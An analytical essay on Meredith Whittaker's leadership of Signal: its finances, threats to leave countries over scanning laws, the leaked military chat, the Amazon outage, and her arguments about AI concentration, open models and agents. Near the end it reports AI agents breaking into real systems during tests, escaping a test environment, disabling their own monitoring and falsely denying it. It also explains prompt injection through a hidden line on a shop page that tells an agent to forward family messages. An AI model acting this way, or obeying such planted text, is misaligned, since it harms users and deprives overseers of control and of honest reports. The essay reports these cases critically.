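Paid backups are one attempt to close the gap. In September 2025 Signal began to offer encrypted backups, free for text messages and recent media, and at $1.99 a month for up to 100 gigabytes of older photos and files. This was the first time Signal had charged for a feature. About 360,000 subscribers would bring in enough to cover the 2024 loss, before storage costs and payment fees. That is less than 1% of Signal's users, who number between 40 and 70 million according to estimates in Mohan (2026), *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões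 de 'apocalipse de IA'*, a BBC interview. Charging for storage also makes sense because storing heavy users' files costs Signal money.

On the same estimates, running Signal cost between 54 and 95 cents per user in 2024. The best argument that the model can last is that, at this cost, a few people paying a few dollars a month can support everyone else. A newcomer trying to copy it could reuse Signal's published code, but would need years of funding before donations arrived. In 2018 the foundation recorded no donations and relied on borrowed money. A messenger that discards most of its data is also much cheaper to run than, say, a search engine or a large AI model. Signal has done better than most people in the industry would have predicted, but it has not shown as much as Whittaker hopes for. It shows that a private messenger can survive without advertising if it finds a patient founder with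 a fortune.

Critics sometimes point to Signal's salaries. In 2024, Whittaker received $795,000 in pay and benefits, and several engineers and managers earned more than $500,000. Her package may be hard to explain to someone who gives $3 a month, but it was about 2% of the budget, so cutting it would save little. She and Lund defended paying as close to industry rates as a nonprofit can, because Signal competes with large companies for specialists.

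### Threats to leave

Whittaker has repeatedly said that Signal would leave a country rather than weaken its encryption. She first made the threat prominently in February 2023, over Britain's Online Safety Bill. The bill let the regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material. A service that cannot read messages could comply only by checking them on the user's phone before encrypting them, a method known as client-side scanning.

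She objects that the same mechanism could search for anything else a government wanted to find, and that criminals and foreign spies would try to break into it. Child protection groups answer that encryption hides abusers and that companies should not be free to build products that leave them unable to notice crimes. Both arguments have merit. Signal collects too little data for anyone, including Whittaker, to say how much abuse passes through it, so she is asking the public to accept a harm that cannot be measured.

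In September 2023 ministers conceded that Ofcom would use the power only when suitable technology existed. The bill became law the next month with the power intact, and Signal stayed in the UK. Whittaker could count the concession as a gain, but a later government could decide that suitable technology now existed.

She made the same threat in Sweden in February 2025, when the government was preparing a law that would have made messaging services store messages for the police. The Swedish armed forces, which had told their personnel to use Signal, also opposed the plan. A 2022 European Union proposal, which critics call "chat control", would have required services to scan for abuse material. Whittaker said in October 2025 that Signal would leave the EU market if the scanning became law. Germany announced its opposition to mandatory scanning within days. In November the member states agreed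 on a text without it, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

It is hard to say how much the threats to leave contributed. WhatsApp also refused to weaken its encryption for Britain, and losing WhatsApp would have angered far more voters. Leaving would hurt the people Whittaker wants to protect, since they would lose easy access to a secure app while their government kept its law. But she had little else to bargain with. Signal cannot weaken its encryption for one country alone, because the weakness would also affect everyone who messages users there.

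### The leaked chat

Signal became world news in March 2025 after Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser, mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group chat on the app. Senior US officials were using the group to discuss coming air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, posted the timing of the attacks there. AFP's *What is Signal and is it secure?* (2025) reported that security professionals rate the app among the most secure in the world, but that it was not designed for White House officials planning a military operation.

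Signal's encryption worked, and Goldberg received the messages because he was a member of the group. When reports spread of a Pentagon memo about a "vulnerability" in Signal, the organization replied that the memo concerned phishing, in which attackers trick users into giving them access. Whittaker defended Signal as the gold standard for private communication.

That answers the complaint about security but not the one about public records. Waltz had set some messages to delete themselves, and the watchdog group American Oversight sued over the officials' failure to preserve them. Disappearing messages protect dissidents and also help officials avoid scrutiny, and Signal cannot tell which of the two is using them. Whittaker wants to hold powerful people to account, but Signal gives them the same privacy as everyone else because it could not treat them differently without being able to identify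 its users.

The episode also showed that encryption protects messages only as they travel between devices. Anything that can read the screen or is part of the chat can still read them. This is why Whittaker now regards AI agents as an existential threat, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*.

### The Amazon outage

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia took down many websites and apps, including Signal. Many users were surprised to learn that the app ran on Amazon. Elon Musk said he no longer trusted Signal.

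Signal had disclosed the arrangement two years earlier, when Whittaker and Lund wrote that it rented servers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and that encryption kept these companies from reading anything. The outage therefore put nobody's messages at risk of exposure, but it did stop people from sending them, a serious problem for an app that Whittaker calls core infrastructure.

She replied a week later on the social network Bluesky. A worldwide service for instant messages and calls needs computers close to its users everywhere, she argued, and only three or four companies own such a network. She thought the question to ask was how the industry had reached a point where Signal had no realistic alternative to renting from one of them. She had made the same complaint about concentration in her farewell note at Google.

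Whittaker is right that Signal could not build its own network. Alphabet's capital spending was $31.5 billion in 2022, about a thousand times Signal's total spending that year. This explains why Signal rents servers, but not why a fault at one supplier was enough to stop it. In 2023 Signal paid Amazon $2.3 million, Google $1.9 million and Microsoft $1.4 million for hosting, according to the filing data on Intellispect. In 2024 it paid Amazon $2.7 million and Microsoft $0.8 million. Three suppliers help in an outage only if each can take over the others' work, and Signal was already short of the money needed to keep spare capacity ready.

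Supporters of decentralized messaging draw a different lesson. In their systems, many organizations run their own servers, so no single failure can cut off everyone. Marlinspike had rejected this design for Signal as early as 2016 because he thought a network with many independent operators was too slow to improve. DeepMind's proofs cover a protocol that Signal has upgraded to resist future quantum computers. Such a change is easier to make when one organization controls the whole service. The drawback is that Signal's users depend on Amazon, and that Signal paid Google $2.2 million in 2024.

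## Her arguments about AI companies and AI agents, 2021 to 2026

Signal rents its servers from companies that Whittaker criticizes, and she thinks most AI developers are just as dependent on them. Her case against the AI industry starts from that dependence. Since 2021 she has extended it to open models, to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user by operating other programs and services) and to people who predict that AI will destroy humanity. Some of her arguments have held up much better than others.

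### AI as a product of surveillance

Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), published just as she joined the FTC, credited the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to data and computing power, not to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. A few companies had more of both than anyone else could match, and the surveillance business model had helped them build up these resources. She argued, as she had in her farewell note at Google, that relying on AI therefore gives these companies power over other institutions.

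Whittaker also worried that the industry can influence what the public learns about AI, because academics who need a company's computers or money are badly placed to criticize it. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

The evidence on research is mixed. A team that surveyed AI researchers told AIhub that academics worry less about a shortage of computing power than policymakers assume. The team explained that researchers without much computing power had already chosen projects that need less. That makes the shortage look less urgent, but it also means that access to it has determined what many academics study, which is close to Whittaker's point.

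She gives new ideas too little credit for progress in AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the same data and chips would have achieved much less without it. Her emphasis on surveillance data has also held up poorly. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public models. Only Google grew out of advertising, and the other two had no search engine or social network to draw on.

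OpenAI and Anthropic did need computing power, and the FTC later collected better evidence on this point than Whittaker had. In January 2024, after she had left, the agency ordered five companies to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the partnerships involved more than $20 billion and that all three cloud companies also developed their own AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore buying an essential input from competitors. They had also given those competitors access to sensitive technical and business information and, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), varying degrees of "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights".

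Lina Khan warned in the FTC's announcement that such deals can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. The staff described risks to competition but did not establish that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson put more weight on AI's promise for innovation and growth in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), three days before he became chair of the FTC. In August, the law firm Troutman still called the report's significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

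Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They had spent about $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Few newcomers could raise such sums, which supports Whittaker's argument. But the companies are plainly competing when they try to outspend one another at this rate, since a secure monopolist would have no reason to do so.

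Whittaker also thinks the spending is dangerous because it pushes companies to release products recklessly, bypassing their own security teams. She told Nolan in November 2025 that companies were nervous about how much they had invested and needed to keep their valuations up every quarter.

### What open models change

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, argued that giving AI models away is not enough by itself to counter concentration in the industry. They had noticed that some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from large technology companies, the firms that open AI was supposed to threaten. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2024.

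In the paper, "open" covers three properties: outsiders can inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. Systems described as open differ widely. Meta let people download LLaMA-2 but disclosed little about its training data. It also wrote its own license, which did not qualify as open source according to the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition. The nonprofit EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under a standard open license, with its training data and detailed documentation.

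Even a system like GPT-Neo needs other things that nobody can download. Widder and colleagues went through them:

- **Programming tools:** Most developers build models with PyTorch or TensorFlow, which are free but came from Meta and Google. Both companies still pay for the work and steer it, so outsiders' models fit easily into their products. TensorFlow also runs especially well on Google's own chips.
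- **Computing power:** Developers need it to train a model and again every time someone uses it. One rough estimate in the paper put a week of running ChatGPT above the whole cost of training GPT-4. Most training also relied on CUDA, software that works only with Nvidia's chips.
- **Data:** Free collections of web text exist, but turning them into good training material takes a lot of labor. The makers of the open model BLOOM combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand.

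They concluded that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a more equal AI industry. They took no position on whether openness is good in general, and acknowledged in a footnote that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratized.

The best reply to the paper is that governments could supply the computing power. BLOOM's makers trained it on a supercomputer built for the French government, though Widder and colleagues treated this as a rare exception. The advocacy group Open Future agreed in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness is no "magic bullet", but concluded that governments should invest in digital public infrastructure. A public computer would address the shortage the paper identifies, but it would have to be very large to matter at 2026 levels of spending.

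In February 2026 Whittaker discussed open models again in an interview with the AI Now Institute. She readily acknowledged that they have practical uses. A factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data confidential, and Signal uses a small one to find and blur faces in photos. But she thought people were applying the prestige of open-source software to something that works differently. She said power in AI was concentrated in the United States and China, and that other countries were right to worry about their sovereignty. She argued that open models appeal to these countries but don't give them the independence they want.

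China's models pose the hardest challenge to this view. By 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. A business or government that dislikes an American company's terms can run one of these instead, and no supplier can take back a downloaded copy. Whittaker undervalues this ability to say no, which she had found missing at Google.

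Her argument about infrastructure still holds, though. Running a large model for millions of people takes a data center, which most users would have to rent. They would also depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing new versions. A country that replaces an American model with a Chinese one has more choice, but it has not become a third AI power alongside the United States and China.

### The agent that does the Christmas shopping

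Whittaker's objection to AI agents is more technical and concerns Signal directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that Copilot, the company's assistant, would be able to do people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat to learn who wanted what. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports that she answered in June 2026 by listing the access this would require. The list is hers, and the other two columns explain what each item would be for and what could go wrong.

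| Access | Use in the shopping task | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signal messages | Learn what relatives want | Copy private conversations |
| Permission to message her siblings | Ask about sizes or colors | Write to them in her name |
| Browser | Find and order presents | Act on sites where she is logged in |
| Credit card | Pay | Buy things for someone else |
| Home address | Arrange delivery | Reveal where she lives |
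| Calendar | Order in time and choose a delivery date | Reveal when she is away |

The agent can get at the text of messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Suppose her brother writes that he would like a blue scarf:

1. His phone encrypts the message, and Signal's server passes on scrambled text that it cannot read.
2. Whittaker's device decrypts the message so that she can read it. The words are now in plain text on her device.
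3. Copilot reads them there, either from the screen or through access that the operating system provides.
4. If the AI model runs in a data center, Copilot sends the words on. That connection may be encrypted too, but the server has to recover the text before the model can work on it.
5. If Copilot writes back to ask about the color, its message is also readable until Signal encrypts it.

Her brother has not agreed to any of this. He chose an app that hides his messages from technology companies, but someone else made a decision on their own device that removed that protection. A relative could always have taken a screenshot, but an agent can capture messages continuously and in every chat.

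Whittaker called the arrangement "a kind of a backdoor". The term is imprecise here, since a backdoor is usually hidden and a user might knowingly turn Copilot on. It is more accurate when a company builds the agent into the operating system. Microsoft is moving toward this with Project Solara, announced in 2026, in which agents replace apps as the main way of using a computer.

She believes the most likely attack is prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the web page it is reading as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those on the page. A dishonest shop could hide a sentence on a product page telling the agent to forward the family's recent messages. Unlike a chatbot with no access to those messages, the Christmas agent could carry out that instruction.

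Whittaker had an earlier and simpler example in Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024 that regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search what they have seen. The pictures would include Signal chats open on the computer, even ones set to disappear. She called Recall "a plaintext honeypot" when speaking to Cox in *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*. After a backlash, Microsoft said it would leave the feature off by default.

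That did not satisfy Signal. In May 2025 it changed its Windows 11 app so that Recall captures only a blank space where the chat should be. Signal used a setting that video services use to stop people recording films, because Microsoft had not given messaging apps a proper way to opt out. The fix also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with software for blind users, so people can turn it off. It does not stop the devices of other people in a chat from recording it.

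One good reply to Whittaker is to tighten the agent's permissions. The agent could see only messages that the user forwards to it, pay with a single-use card number, and ask before sending anything. Meta says its AI features in WhatsApp likewise cannot read messages unless users share them. Such limits would remove most of the danger from the Christmas example, but also much of the convenience, because the user would have to read the family chat and pick out the useful parts.

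Another reply is that the model could run on the user's own device, so that no message text goes to a company's server. Whittaker told AI Now that large language models are not small enough for this. Her claim is too sweeping, because phone makers already ship small language models, and her own 2023 paper acknowledged limited uses of AI on devices. But a small model is less capable, and a malicious web page can still make it send data out.

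Some companies instead promise to process messages on servers they cannot look into. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, now runs an AI chat service called Confer and says only its users can read their conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). He thinks the large AI companies could offer the same. Whittaker has scorned WhatsApp's version, accusing the company of counting its own server as one of the "ends" in end-to-end encryption.

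She has a point about the label, but Signal also relies on a sealed part of a server's processor when it matches users' contacts. Her disagreement must therefore be about how much to entrust to such a system, and whole conversations are more sensitive than a list of phone numbers. Private processing also leaves prompt injection unsolved, because an agent may still follow the wrong instructions even if nobody can spy on it.

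This is the most convincing of her arguments about AI because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Even an honest company would have to give the agent this access for the product to work as Suleyman described. The replies show that safer agents are possible, though they would do less.

### Her dispute with forecasts of catastrophe

Whittaker is much less sympathetic to the fear that AI might kill everyone. In October 2026 she told Mohan that it had no scientific basis and the real risk was careless use. The subject was in the news because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit over it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance that AI kills all humans in roughly the next ten years at 10%, according to Jones (2026), whose *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* is a scathing attack on such predictions.

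Her example came from a CNN story about an analyst at a US special operations command who asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relayed CNN's account that the chatbot invented a nuclear smuggling threat. The United States reportedly prepared a military response. Whittaker said that a system that nearly starts a war with false intelligence cannot count as superintelligent by any standard.

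Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, used the story for the same purpose in The Guardian. It may not be fully reliable. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified it. If it is true, it supports Whittaker's warning about careless use but not her dismissal of catastrophe, since a war between the United States and China would be a catastrophe. One chatbot's blunder also does not show the limits of other systems, and the following month AI agents completed the proofs about Signal's own code.

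She had made a moral version of the argument in 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind chatbots, left Google. Hinton told interviewers that AI would become much more intelligent than people and asked how humanity would survive it (Fortune, 2023). Whittaker replied that AI already threatened the existence of low-paid workers, disabled people and others with little power. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* (Belshaw) quotes her objection that waiting until AI endangers "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

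That complaint about whose problems get attention is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton was right. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she also said that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. The worry is that a capable system, conscious or not, could pursue something its operators do not want, and that they could fail to notice or stop it in time.

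AI companies reported examples of such behavior in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

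OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune, and one of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A week after Whittaker's BBC interview, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of them then falsely denied doing so.

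Whittaker could reasonably say that part of this evidence supports her, since connecting a hacking test to the internet is careless. But carelessness does not explain why a model carried on despite signs that its target was real, or why an agent gave a false account of its actions. None of these incidents came close to killing anyone, and nobody can calculate a 10% chance of extinction from them, so she is right to distrust that number. Still, it is no longer reasonable to say that the underlying fear has no scientific basis.

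She also has not shown that the fear distracts from ordinary harms. The measures that follow from her criticism of agents, such as narrow permissions and no access without a clear need, would also limit an agent that acts against its instructions. Marlinspike combines the two concerns more easily. He objects to AI companies scanning everyone's conversations for misuse, and proposes that they instead use specialized models to watch the AI systems for dangerous tendencies.

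### Workers as a check on AI

Whittaker also returned to the subject of organizing when she discussed Hinton's departure. She told Fast Company that she had not seen him at any rally or action at Google, or supporting Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers whom the company had forced out. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who stay silent help make it unsafe. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

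In the same interview she said she had expected to lose her job from the moment the Project Maven letter became widely known. She also said she had been "fired", a stronger word than her 2019 resignation supports. Google maintains that she chose to leave.

Hinton had said on CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed but doubted that it was more effective, because workers who stay can collectively refuse to do the work. "Without people doing it, it doesn't happen," she said. Her best evidence is Maven, where protests helped to end a contract. Her criticism would apply equally to Coxon, who could no longer join such a refusal after he quit Anthropic.

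But Hinton reached a far larger audience after he resigned than he had inside Google, and a public warning does not need the support of a strike. Workers' leverage may also be shrinking. AI companies increasingly use their own agents to write software and run experiments, so a refusal by part of the staff would stop less of the work than in 2018.

Whittaker put less emphasis on workers in her 2026 interview with AI Now. She asked, much as she had when she left Google, how a handful of people had come to make "socially significant decisions on behalf of everyone else". This time she named public scrutiny and democratic oversight as the missing checks.
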